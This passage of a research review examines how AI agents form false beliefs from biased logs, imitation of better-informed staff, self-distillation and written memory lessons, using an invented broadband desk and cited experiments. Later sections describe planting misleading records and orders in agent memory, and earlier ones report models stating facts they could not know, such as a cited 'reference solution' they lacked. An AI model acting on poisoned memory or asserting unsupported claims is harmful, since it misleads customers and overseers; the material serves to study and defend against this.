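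This works only if the agent keeps the random refusals separate from the old log. If it pools all its new cases with the staff's cases, the 3,400 old refusals lower the average outcome for refusals. The agent would then need about 26,000 random refusals, or 520,000 cases in all, before refusals looked better than credits.

Staff overrides can also produce refusals without correcting the agent's belief. If the agent offers everyone a credit and staff cancel those on flagged accounts, the agent sees credits succeed 85% of the time and refusals 40%, so credits seem to raise the success rate by 45 percentage points. The desk as a whole succeeds in 71.5% of cases, which is the best it can do with these two actions, so managers who look at the overall results have no reason to look for a mistake.

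An agent may also see no point in exploring. Halpern and colleagues model an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete and values discovering something unforeseen. Even this agent finds unfamiliar actions attractive only when it expects little from familiar ones. At the desk, an agent would have to value a discovery highly to give up an action that works 65.5% of the time for one it expects to work 48.2% of the time.

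Varied cases can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. If the agent's best guess differs from customer to customer, it will grant credit to some and refuse it to others, and so collect data on both actions. Slivkins and colleagues find that this can work when success depends linearly on the recorded features and the cases are diverse enough. If the agent can assume only that similar cases have similar success rates, it fails in almost all instances without deliberate exploration.

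A large enough change in conditions can force the agent to reconsider. This could happen if a storm damages many lines and the agent judges credits by recent cases.

| Share of accounts flagged | Success if all get a credit | Success if none do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (normal) | 65.5% | 68.0% | keeps giving credits |
| 50% | 52.5% | 60.0% | keeps giving credits |
| 60% | 46.0% | 56.0% | starts refusing |

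At 50%, the loss from giving credits triples to 7.5 points, but credits still beat the agent's estimate of 48.2% for refusals. At 60%, credits fall below that estimate. The agent then tries refusals, finds they do better than it expected, and keeps refusing after the storm. An agent that averaged over its whole history might not react before the storm ended.

Small changes can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, imagine two countries that normally grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. An analyst who compares countries finds that refusing a monopoly brings a welfare of zero, while granting one brings 3.3 on average. If both countries refused, the investor would stay and each would get 4, but the data contain no case in which both refuse.

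An agent may also rethink its model when it sees a result the model can't explain. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escape, and the payoff is −5. This result was impossible under his model, so he abandons the model and withdraws the bounty.

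Support cases rarely refute a theory this clearly, because a customer may or may not come back under almost any theory. Halpern and colleagues describe a similarly noisy setting, in which an agent believes that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action the agent takes, it eventually concludes from the results that the other must be better, so it switches back and forth forever. It never discards its beliefs, because no single outcome is impossible under them.

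The desk agent's drop from 82.0% to 65.5% is far too large to be chance, but the agent's rule can only respond by lowering its estimate for credits. To question the figure for refusals as well, the agent would need to consider that staff had chosen whom to credit using something it couldn't see.

### Whether real outcomes correct errors by themselves

Companies can expect deployment to correct some mistakes without any special design, because somebody notices the bad results. According to Fudenberg and Levine, this happens when a false belief leads someone to *adopt* a bad policy, as the governor did, because the policy then produces evidence against the belief. No such evidence appears when a false belief leads someone to *avoid* a good policy.

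They compared the two kinds of mistake by simulating an agent that chose between a familiar action, known to pay 0, and a new one that paid +1 or −1. The agent updated its beliefs rationally. Its patience was the weight it gave to each period relative to the one before. The last two columns show how often it took the right action, with later periods counting for less.

| Average payoff expected from the new action | True average payoff (opposite sign) | Patience | Wrongly expected the new action to be better | Wrongly expected it to be worse |
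|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10.2% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 39.2% | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 47.5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 70.6% | 96.5% |

The zeros are cases in which the agent never tried the better action. Patient agents sometimes tried it and usually learned that it was better. But their initial beliefs carried only as much weight as four or five observations, whereas the desk agent's belief about refusals rests on 3,400.

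The desk agent makes both kinds of mistake at once. It overestimates credits by 16.5 points, and its own results correct that. It also underestimates refusals by 19.8 points, and because of this it never tries them. It stays stuck as long as

believed rate for refusals (48.2%) < true rate for credits (65.5%) < true rate for refusals (68.0%).

If the log had understated the success rate of refusals by less than 2.5 points, the agent would have started with an estimate above 65.5%. The disappointing results from credits would then have led it to try refusals and discover its mistake. So the objection holds when the agent's belief about the untried action is nearly right. But a large loss is not enough to correct the error. At desk C, which had the same log, giving everyone a credit succeeds in 60.2% of cases, while refusing everyone would succeed in 80.4%. The agent would still keep giving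 credits, because 60.2% is better than the 48.2% it expects from refusals.

Small everyday variations in behavior can correct some false beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that firms could stay wrong for long about how changing their prices affects profits, because prices vary slightly all the time and firms see the results. But the agent at the desk could vary the size of the credit and still learn little about refusing it, because even a small credit closes the ticket.

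In Formenti's model, more informative feedback shrinks the set of behaviours that can persist in this way. An agent that has never refused a credit can still suspect that credits do harm if it reads a returning customer's message saying her repair was cancelled when she got one, but not if it receives only "repeat contact: yes".

Laboratory games suggest that people lose a lot of money by not knowing what other choices would bring. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing how responders would react to other offers as responders lost by knowingly turning down money. Players typically had only about ten rounds, so these experiments can't show how long such mistakes would last with more practice.

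## Theory and training studies: copying staff who know more than the agent

The invented broadband desk could also ignore outcomes and train its agent to copy the staff. Of the cases staff handle, 70.55% end without a repeat contact, compared with 68.0% if the desk refused every credit. But the staff do better because they see the account flag, which the agent doesn't see.

### The best copy of someone who sees more

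Suppose all the complaints look the same to the agent. From the staff's records, it can learn only how often they give a credit, which is 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 10% = 66% of the time. It can imitate them most closely by giving credits at random to 66% of accounts, flagged or not.

| Who decides | Credits on unflagged accounts | Credits on flagged accounts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90% | 10% | 70.55% |
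| Agent that copies the staff's average | 66% | 66% | 66.35% |
| Agent that always takes the staff's most common action | 100% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Agent that refuses everyone | 0% | 0% | 68.0% |

The *imitation gap* is the loss that remains when a learner copies a demonstrator who sees more than it does. At the desk, this gap is 4.2 percentage points. The agent could recover 1.65 of those points by refusing everyone, but it would need to see the flag to recover the other 2.55. More examples of staff decisions would only make its estimate of the 66% more precise.

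Extra information doesn't always cause this problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of training methods for language models, describes a self-driving system in which one program learned to drive from an exact map of the scene and a second program, with only a camera, learned by copying the first. This worked because the second program could work out from the camera image what the first had read from the map. An agent at the desk could do the same if customers with line faults described their problem differently from everyone else.

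A demonstrator who sees more than the learner may also never show it how to find things out. In a grid puzzle that Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) use in *RAIL*, the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares and walks straight to the goal. The student sees only the three squares in front of it, so it has to turn and look before it moves. The teacher never turns, so a student that copies it doesn't learn to look. Similarly, staff at the desk don't ask customers whether an engineer is due, because they can see this on their screen, and an agent that copies them won't learn to ask for missing facts.

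### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Developers of language models create the same situation on purpose. In *on-policy self-distillation*, one model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives a maths problem and writes an attempt. The teacher receives the same problem plus *privileged information*, usually a worked solution, and reads the student's attempt. At each point in the attempt, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

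Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a limit on how well this can work. Let *z* be everything the student sees, *R* the privileged information and *A* the next token or action. The teacher's probabilities are *q*(*A* | *z*, *R*) and the student's are *p*(*A* | *z*), without *R*. The loss is the average over *R* of KL(*q* ‖ *p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *p* is from *q* and is zero only when they are equal. According to the proposition:

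- the best student uses the average of the teacher's probabilities over *R*, written *q̄*;
- the loss that remains is the mutual information between *A* and *R* given *z*, which measures how much knowing *R* would help someone predict the teacher's action.

The proof splits the loss into two parts:

average of KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = average of KL(*q* ‖ *q̄*) + KL(*q̄* ‖ *p*).

Training can change only *p*, which appears only in the last term. That term falls to zero when the student matches the average. The other term depends on the teacher alone and is zero only if the teacher would act the same way whatever *R* was.

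At the desk, *R* is the flag and *A* is the decision about the credit. An agent that gives credits by coin toss has a loss of 0.53 bits per case, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The loss is lowest, at 0.46 bits, when the agent gives credits 66% of the time. It could reach zero only if the staff ignored the flag.

Hossain and colleagues point out limits to the proposition. It describes the plain loss, but their training method caps how much any single token can contribute. Also, a capable enough student could work out the solution the teacher was shown, because it follows from the maths problem. A more capable agent would still have to guess at an account flag, since a customer's complaint doesn't reveal it.

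### What informed teachers do to language models

Hossain's group measured how much the teacher's advantage depends on the information it is given. They took attempts by Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, cut them off at points between 10% and 90% of their length, and had the model continue with various kinds of help. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

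| Help given to the model | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Worked solution (the teacher) | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |

The teacher's advantage is largest on failed attempts, where the student is least able to reproduce it. At both sizes, about 70% of the training used attempts that never reached a correct answer. Even so, average scores on three maths competitions rose by 3.05 points at 1.7B, 1.98 at 4B and only 0.14 at 8B. Copying can therefore help despite an imitation gap, because the student may still be able to reproduce some of what an informed teacher does.

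In other experiments, informed teachers made models perform worse. Robert and Qader's review, which covers work up to August 2026, reports losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length before answering. That figure is a relative drop reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-1.7B's score on the same three competitions fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, or 6.4 percentage points. Four other models lost between 0.8 and 5.7 points.

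Kaur and colleagues also tested whether the extra information was to blame by training the 1.7B student with a larger, 8B teacher. The student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher was also given a worked solution.

A teacher who knows the answer may have no reason to hesitate. In a 4B model, the median share of positions with several plausible continuations fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% once the teacher had the full solution. Like the student in the grid puzzle, students trained this way were copying someone who didn't need to search. They used words such as "wait" and "maybe" less often and wrote shorter answers. They did about as well as before, or better, when they had to be brief, but worse when they had room for long reasoning.

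It is unclear why the same 1.7B model gained 3 points in one study and lost 6 in the other. The two groups used different loss functions, and Hossain's group chose among several saved versions of each model. Each competition has about 30 problems, and Robert and Qader warn that a single problem can move a score by more than three points. Kaur's group repeated the training with three random seeds and every run scored below the original model, so their result is better replicated. But when they turned off the student's long reasoning during training, a 4B model kept almost the same score. The proposition guarantees that some loss remains, but not that the student will get worse at the task.

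The size of the difference between teacher and student doesn't predict the result either. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), giving the teacher the solution moved it further from the student in all 12 settings, but the largest gains came from the kind of training in which it moved less. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that giving the teacher a chain of reasoning as well as the solution increased the initial difference but lowered the student's final accuracy.

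### Replies that state what the agent cannot know

A written reply contains facts as well as a decision. Suppose a staff member reads a customer's records on her screen and writes, "Your line has a fault, and an engineer will come on Thursday." The training example contains only the customer's complaint and her reply. An agent that copies such replies learns to announce faults and dates when customers complain about outages, but not that someone must look them up first. It may then promise a visit to a customer whose line has no fault.

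In *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, Zhang (2026) gives an example from mathematics. A model that had learned from a teacher with access to worked solutions later cited a "reference solution" while solving a problem alone, though it had none.

Stoianov and colleagues faced this problem with the bank's referral programme. Unsupported claims were common in the staff replies. Only 54.8% had nothing unresolved, so discarding every reply with a gap would have removed nearly half.

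The researchers first tried removing unsupported claims from the replies and training the model to copy the edited versions. The resulting agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on conversations that GPT-5.5 generated using the agent's tools. The researchers suggest that the deleted claims were often the ones that answered the customer's question.

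They then used staff replies as lists of claims to check. Unsupported claims went to editors and developers, who added missing rules to the documents or gave the agent access to more data. Supported claims became part of a reward, whose core is

*p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*).

Here *p*, from 0 to 1, measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved in this conversation supports the facts in its answer. The score *c* measures how many of the *supported* staff claims the answer covers, and is lower if the answer misses what the customer wanted.

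For example, an answer with full support that covers half of those claims earns 1 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.65. If the agent adds a date without retrieving evidence for it and *p* falls to 0.75, the reward drops to about 0.49, even if the date is true. Copying the date from the staff reply doesn't help, because unsupported staff claims don't count towards *c*.

The full reward adds as much as 0.2 for consulting the relevant documents and subtracts for breaking service rules, missing the customer's need or generating too much text. In training, the model produced eight responses to each conversation, and each update made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

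Early versions of the reward showed that it needs both scores. When only coverage was rewarded, a judge model flagged 77% of the agent's answers for unsupported or rule-breaking content. Rewarding only support lowered this to 25%, but the agent gave more evasive answers and met the customer's need in only 62% of cases.

The offline test used 500 real conversations that the bank's old bot had passed to staff. All the agents below are versions of Qwen3.6-27B.

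| Training | Answers flagged | Customer's need met | Cases answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Copying rewritten staff replies | 23.7% | 55.2% | 74.6% |
| Copying GPT-5.5's conversations, after filtering | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Claim-level reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The agent trained with the claim-level reward had the fewest flagged answers, but it addressed customers' needs less often than the agent trained to copy GPT-5.5. The percentages also depend on the judge, which was GPT-5.5 here. Another model, Kimi K3, flagged only 4.5% and 1.5% of answers from the last two agents, though all four judges tested ranked those two agents in the same order. Giving the final agent the correct passages in place of its own search results hardly changed its rate of flagged answers, so poor search explains few of the remaining errors.

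A nine-day randomised trial with about 19,000 customers compared the candidates in live use.

| Agent | Conversations closed without staff | Change in staff time per customer | Critical errors in reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule-based bot | 63.3% | – | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | not reported |
| Copying GPT-5.5's conversations | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Claim checks plus a reward for staff-like style | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
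| Final claim-level reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

In offline comparisons that used model staff answers as a reference, a judge preferred the agent rewarded for staff-like style to the final version 74.2% of the time, excluding ties. But in live use, that agent closed fewer conversations than the final version. Reviewers found unsupported facts in 5.0% of answers from the agent that copied GPT-5.5 and in 0.6% of answers from the final version.

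The bank then compared the final agent with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations for each. Staff weren't needed to close 80.8% of the final agent's conversations, compared with 63.3% of the old bot's. The rate of repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9% for the final agent and 34.1% for the old bot. Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the final agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. But the two systems also had different tools and documents, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

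The nine-day trial is better evidence about training, but its imitating agent copied GPT-5.5, and no live agent simply copied staff replies. The bank's agent also only looks up and explains information, and makes no decisions like the one about the credit.

### When an agent takes its own action as evidence

In a longer conversation, an agent reads its own earlier messages before it writes the next one. In a staff transcript, the earlier messages carry information about the flag, because staff had checked the account before giving or refusing a credit. Only 4.5% of credited accounts have a flag, against 79.4% of refused ones. When the imitating agent gives a credit at random, the chance of a flag is still 30%. But it has learned to continue staff transcripts, so it proceeds as if the chance were 4.5%.

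Pedro Ortega and co-authors described this mistake in 2021, in *Shaking the Foundations*. It affects sequence models, which learn to predict what comes next in a series of words or actions. The "do" notation shows the difference:

- P(flag | *A* = credit) = 4.5%, when staff chose the credit
- P(flag | do(*A* = credit)) = 30%, when the agent chose it without seeing the flag

The mistake can make the agent more confident with every step. Suppose a customer keeps asking for more credits without revealing anything about the fault, and staff decide each request separately, at the usual rates for flagged and unflagged accounts.

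| Credits the agent has already given | Chance of a flag implied by staff transcripts | Real chance | Chance that the agent gives another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 30% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 30% | 90% |

If the agent had happened to refuse the first request, its chance of giving a credit on the second would be only 26%. The agent would also tell customers things that fit its random choice. If staff always mentioned a line fault on flagged accounts and never on others, the agent would tell about 79% of the customers it refused that they had a fault, though only 30% of them would have one. These numbers illustrate how the error works but don't measure how often real support agents make it.

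Ortega and co-authors solve this by having the agent treat its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about hidden facts, while still learning from what happens in response. The desk could have the agent conduct practice conversations and have staff mark the right next step at each point. The agent's earlier credits would then be unrelated to the flag, so the agent would stop treating them as evidence about it.

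At least part of the conversation history is worth keeping. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies how to imitate experts who see some of the hidden variables, and recommends using the history because it can contain information about those variables. For example, a customer might write that "the engineer is coming on Thursday", which the agent may have no other way of knowing.

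### What each remedy gives up

Giving the agent the missing information removes the cause of the gap. If the desk's agent could read the flag and copied the staff perfectly, it would succeed in 70.55% of cases, the same rate as the staff. Stoianov's group estimated that doing this for the bank would take about five days of editing and a week of work on the tools. But some records have to stay private, and unwritten rules are hard to find.

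**Hiding information from the teacher.** In RAIL, the teacher and student share an internal representation that keeps only what both can observe. The teacher learns the task from that representation, and training keeps its private details out, so the student can use the same policy. The teacher can no longer use those details to do the task. Staff who couldn't see the flag would succeed in at most 68.0% of cases, so the desk would want to hide the flag only in practice cases made for training.

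A related method lets the teacher keep its information but penalises it for actions the student can't match. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) reports experiments in which this penalty lowered the teacher's own performance. Zhang compromises by showing one teacher the first half of a solution and adding a limited share of the difference that seeing the rest would make. The resulting models scored 2.3 points higher on average and took 21.7% fewer unsupported shortcuts than models trained with a fully informed teacher.

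**Filtering what the student learns from.** Removing unsupported claims can also remove useful content, as happened with the bank's rewritten replies. A filter that checks only factual claims can miss decisions that rest on hidden information. For example, "I'm sorry, I can't offer you a credit" would pass because it makes no claim about the line, even though the refusal depended on the flag.

Hossain and colleagues instead train only on attempts that reach a correct final answer. Scores rose by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes. The method needs answers that a program can check, and it largely skips problems the student never solves. The 1.7B model also had to generate about 16 times as much text during training.

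**Learning from outcomes after imitation.** An agent that gives credits at random to 66% of accounts collects unbiased data, so it can learn that refusals work better. It can then raise its success rate from 66.35% to 68.0%, the most it can reach without the flag. But it would need about 6,000 cases to bring the margin of error down to 2.5 points, the difference in success rate between refusals and credits, and many customers would get the worse treatment in the meantime.

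The starting point can also affect what the agent learns later. Stoianov's group trained two models with the claim-level reward, one of which had first copied GPT-5.5. That model met customers' needs slightly more often than the one trained on the reward alone (74.2% against 71.5%), but it answered fewer cases in text (77.0% against 88.9%). At the desk, the result would depend on how the copy chooses its actions. If developers set it to always take the more likely action, it would give everyone a credit and collect no evidence about refusals.

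## Experiments: false lessons in agents' memory

A written lesson can change an agent's behaviour after a single case. After the outage, for example, the agent at the invented broadband desk might write a rule against refusing credits. Researchers can read, replace or delete such a rule, so they can test how one piece of text affects later decisions.

### From a run to a rule

Most systems of this kind follow the same steps:

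1. The program saves a record of the run, with the task, the agent's actions and their results.
2. A test, a customer's reaction or a second model marks the run as a success or a failure.
3. A language model reads the record and writes one or more lessons.
4. The program stores each lesson, usually with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text.
5. When a new task arrives, the program looks for lessons with similar embeddings and adds them to the agent's prompt.

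*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how lessons written this way affect the next decision, using the writing instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. ReasoningBank gives the model one instruction after a success and another after a failure. After a failure, the instruction is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that in future. The model can write up to three lessons, each with a title, a sentence on when to use it and a little advice.

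That instruction presupposes that something went wrong in the run, but good decisions can also fail. At the desk, refusing a credit is the better action on a flagged account, yet 60% of the flagged customers who are refused contact the desk again. In the 10,000 staff cases used earlier, 1,760 refusals were followed by repeat contact, and 1,620 of those (92%) were on flagged accounts.

An agent that wrote one lesson after each failure would therefore write 1,760 lessons against refusing credits and 1,185 against giving them. If a coin toss had decided whether to give each credit, the agent would have written about 1,600 against refusing and 1,725 against giving, so slightly more than half would have favoured refusing, which is the better general rule.

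### Lessons from bad luck

Nakayashiki's experiment uses 256 invented worlds. Each has a routine task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that can do it at the same cost. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, one tool succeeds 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%.

In each world, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of an earlier run. The agent picked either the better or the worse tool, and the run either succeeded or hit a temporary error, such as a server being briefly unavailable. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the earlier run's result and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. Nakayashiki published the design and the analysis code before the main run, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

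The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool when the earlier run had used the better one.

| Memory item | Earlier run succeeded | Earlier run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from that run | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the opposite outcome | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The main measure compares how much the outcome mattered with a lesson and without one:

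(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points,

with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6. The models almost always ignored the failure when they had only an irrelevant fact in memory. They also ignored the failure lesson when the better tool had just succeeded. It was the lesson and the news of the failure together that changed their choice. But no memory item simply repeated that the tool had failed, so the experiment can't separate the lesson's advice from the effect of reading the bad news twice.

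Half of the logs stated that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points with this statement and 18.1 points without it. Switching tools is clearly a mistake only when the log includes the statement. Otherwise, a recent failure might indicate a fault that is still there, though the models seldom switched for that reason unless they had read the lesson.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the four conditions that make up the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. For all five, the results ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. The other six models showed effects of 10.5 to 35.2 points. Each model read only its own lessons, so it is unclear whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or used them less carefully.

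In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure in about eight runs was to be expected and was no reason to switch.

Searching lessons for the name of the worse tool wouldn't find the harmful ones. The name appeared in 67% of Opus's failure lessons, which didn't affect Opus's choices, and in none of Grok 4.7's, which did lead to mistakes. Testing whether a model obeys planted commands could also miss the problem. Lessons from bad luck misled both Kimi K3 and Grok, but when the memory item was only an order to use the worse tool first, Kimi never obeyed it and Grok did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers.

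Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The main measure was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. The log may have limited the effect by showing that the other tool was better. Another possible reason is that the success instruction contains no request for a change. Nakayashiki tested neither explanation, and the result applies only to agents that have such a log.

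### Two changes to the writing instruction

Nakayashiki also tried two revised instructions. One adds three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other uses the same wording after successes and failures and invites the writer to say so if nothing needs to change.

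The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better tool had failed by chance, for the six models with the largest effects and for all eleven together.

| Model | Original instruction | Three added sentences | Same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant fact instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
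| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Using the same instruction for both outcomes worked better on average, but it hardly helped Mistral Large 4. An agent encouraged to change nothing might be slower to notice that a tool had really broken, but the experiment doesn't test for this because every failure in it was a temporary error.

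### Bad luck and hidden causes

Nakayashiki's experiment tests false lessons that arise by chance, not from hidden causes. No hidden variable influenced both the choice of tool and the outcome. The reader had a log that showed which tool was better, so a model that checked the lesson against it could find the mistake. At the desk, however, the log is biased in favour of credits, so an agent that checked it would find support for the rule against refusing.

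The revised instructions discourage drawing a rule from one outcome, so they would help an agent that had only the outage case. They would not help an agent that also had the staff's log, because the log makes refusing a credit look unsound. The writer could follow the three added sentences exactly and still recommend a credit.

The models in the experiment followed a bad lesson more than one time in ten, even though they could see the right answer. Agents may follow such lessons more often when a hidden cause keeps them from seeing it, but nobody has measured this with the same design.

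### Memories built to mislead

Another way to study the problem is to fill an agent's memory with misleading patterns. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) does this with three kinds, illustrated here from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks:

- *Explicit confounding*: a recorded fact explains the pattern. Agents that visit the fridge first often succeed, but only because their task is to cool something, and the memory includes the type of task.
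- *Unmeasured confounding*: the explanation is not on record. Well-trained agents both explore in a spiral and succeed, and nothing in memory says how well trained an agent was.
- *Collider bias*: the way records enter memory or come out of it creates the pattern. Runs are short if the agent cools the food efficiently or finds it in a lucky place. If the memory favours short runs, the lucky place can look connected with success. The short run is the *collider*, something that two other things both influence.

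To find such patterns, the researchers treated each query, memory state, piece of reasoning and response as a variable in a causal graph. They used time order and the known rules of each simulator to set the direction of the arrows. Across four datasets, they found 21,972 pairs of variables that were correlated although no chain of arrows led from one to the other. They then added these misleading patterns to the agent's memory, but not to the tasks, and asked questions that encouraged the agent to rely on them.

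The table shows results for the model Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld. A-Mem and Mem0 find memories by comparing embeddings, and G-Memory and AriGraph store them as linked nodes. The last three columns show how often the agent relied on each kind of pattern.

| Memory system | Accuracy on normal tasks | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
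| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory made the agent better at ordinary tasks but also much more likely to follow misleading patterns. The second result is partly due to the experiment's design, because an agent without memory never saw the planted records. The figures show that agents act on such records when they find them, but they don't measure how often agents would write such records themselves.

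Some questions also penalise reasonable predictions. In one example from a shopping dataset, the question is whether a purchase will succeed when the product description says "premium quality", and "yes" counts as the misled answer. The supposed hidden cause is the seller's marketing budget, which leads to both polished descriptions and suitable products. If the budget does have both effects, the description does help predict success.

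Similarly, an agent at the desk would be right to predict that a customer who got a credit from staff won't come back, but wrong to expect that giving everyone a credit would drive customers away. A question from ALFWorld about whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral tests for that kind of mistake more directly.

### Whether the labels prove a hidden cause

The benchmark's procedure can't establish that an unmeasured confounder exists. It labels two correlated variables "unmeasured confounding" if the graph records neither a common cause of both nor a chain of causes connecting them, but the graph may be missing an arrow.

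Desks A and B from the theory section show why this matters. A hidden flag creates the apparent benefit of credits at desk A but not at desk B. Both desks produce the same log, so a procedure that uses only the log must give them the same label.

The researchers also tested whether each pair's correlation disappeared when they held a recorded cause fixed. They couldn't hold a hidden cause fixed, so they used a *proxy*, a recorded variable that the hidden cause influences. A proxy captures only part of its cause, so some correlation may remain even if the hidden cause explains all of it. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that a remaining correlation could also mean that one variable directly affects the other.

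The researchers treat opposite results as confirmation in their examples. In ALFWorld, they held the exploration pattern fixed and reported that it still correlated with success, which they took as evidence of a hidden cause. But a pattern that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. In the shopping example, they held the product description fixed across sellers with different marketing budgets and took the absence of a correlation as confirmation, though the catalogue doesn't list budgets.

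The data also make some of the labels doubtful. The ALFWorld graph comes from 1,200 expert runs, so agent quality, the supposed hidden cause, should vary little. The shopping dataset has 3,187 pairs labelled as unmeasured confounding, but only 81 recorded runs.

The paper says an algorithm called FCI detected the hidden causes in its examples. FCI can sometimes infer that two variables share a hidden cause by examining which other recorded variables are related to each of them. It needs suitable extra variables and assumes that causal effects don't cancel each other out. FCI couldn't tell desk A from desk B using only a record of credits and repeat contacts.

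Agents still follow patterns in their memories despite these problems, but the 61.8% measures their reliance on patterns that may not be confounders.

### Correcting the embeddings

*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a correction called CAMEL, which changes the embeddings of memories and leaves their text alone. Entries written in the same step share a context, such as standing at the countertop with a tomato in hand. CAMEL stores

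embedding of the new entry − average embedding of earlier entries in that step,

so that what remains reflects the entry's own content more than its setting. To avoid collider bias, it decides whether to store an entry by how different it is from existing ones, without considering the outcome.

CAMEL makes a second correction when the agent retrieves memories. It finds directions in which embeddings vary more between steps than within them, and treats this variation as differences in context. It then ranks the retrieved memories that depend least on those directions first.

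With the model Llama 4 and G-Memory, CAMEL raised ALFWorld accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0% and lowered reliance on unmeasured confounding from 57.6% to 38.3%. With AriGraph, it raised accuracy from 71.6% to 83.2% and lowered this reliance from 61.8% to 42.5%. A version of inverse propensity weighting, adapted to give less weight to frequent combinations in memory, lowered the reliance only to 54.8% with G-Memory and 58.4% with AriGraph.

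CAMEL would not solve the desk's problem. It changes which cases the agent reads first, but staff would still have refused most of the customers with line faults. Refusals would still look worse than credits in the cases the agent retrieved, unless something in the customers' messages revealed the flag.

### A right answer with no method behind it

Lessons from successes can be harmful too. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from WebArena, a test in which agents use copies of real websites. In one task, on a copy of the code-sharing site GitLab, the agent had to find the repositories with more than 100 stars that the user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and its lesson was to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold.

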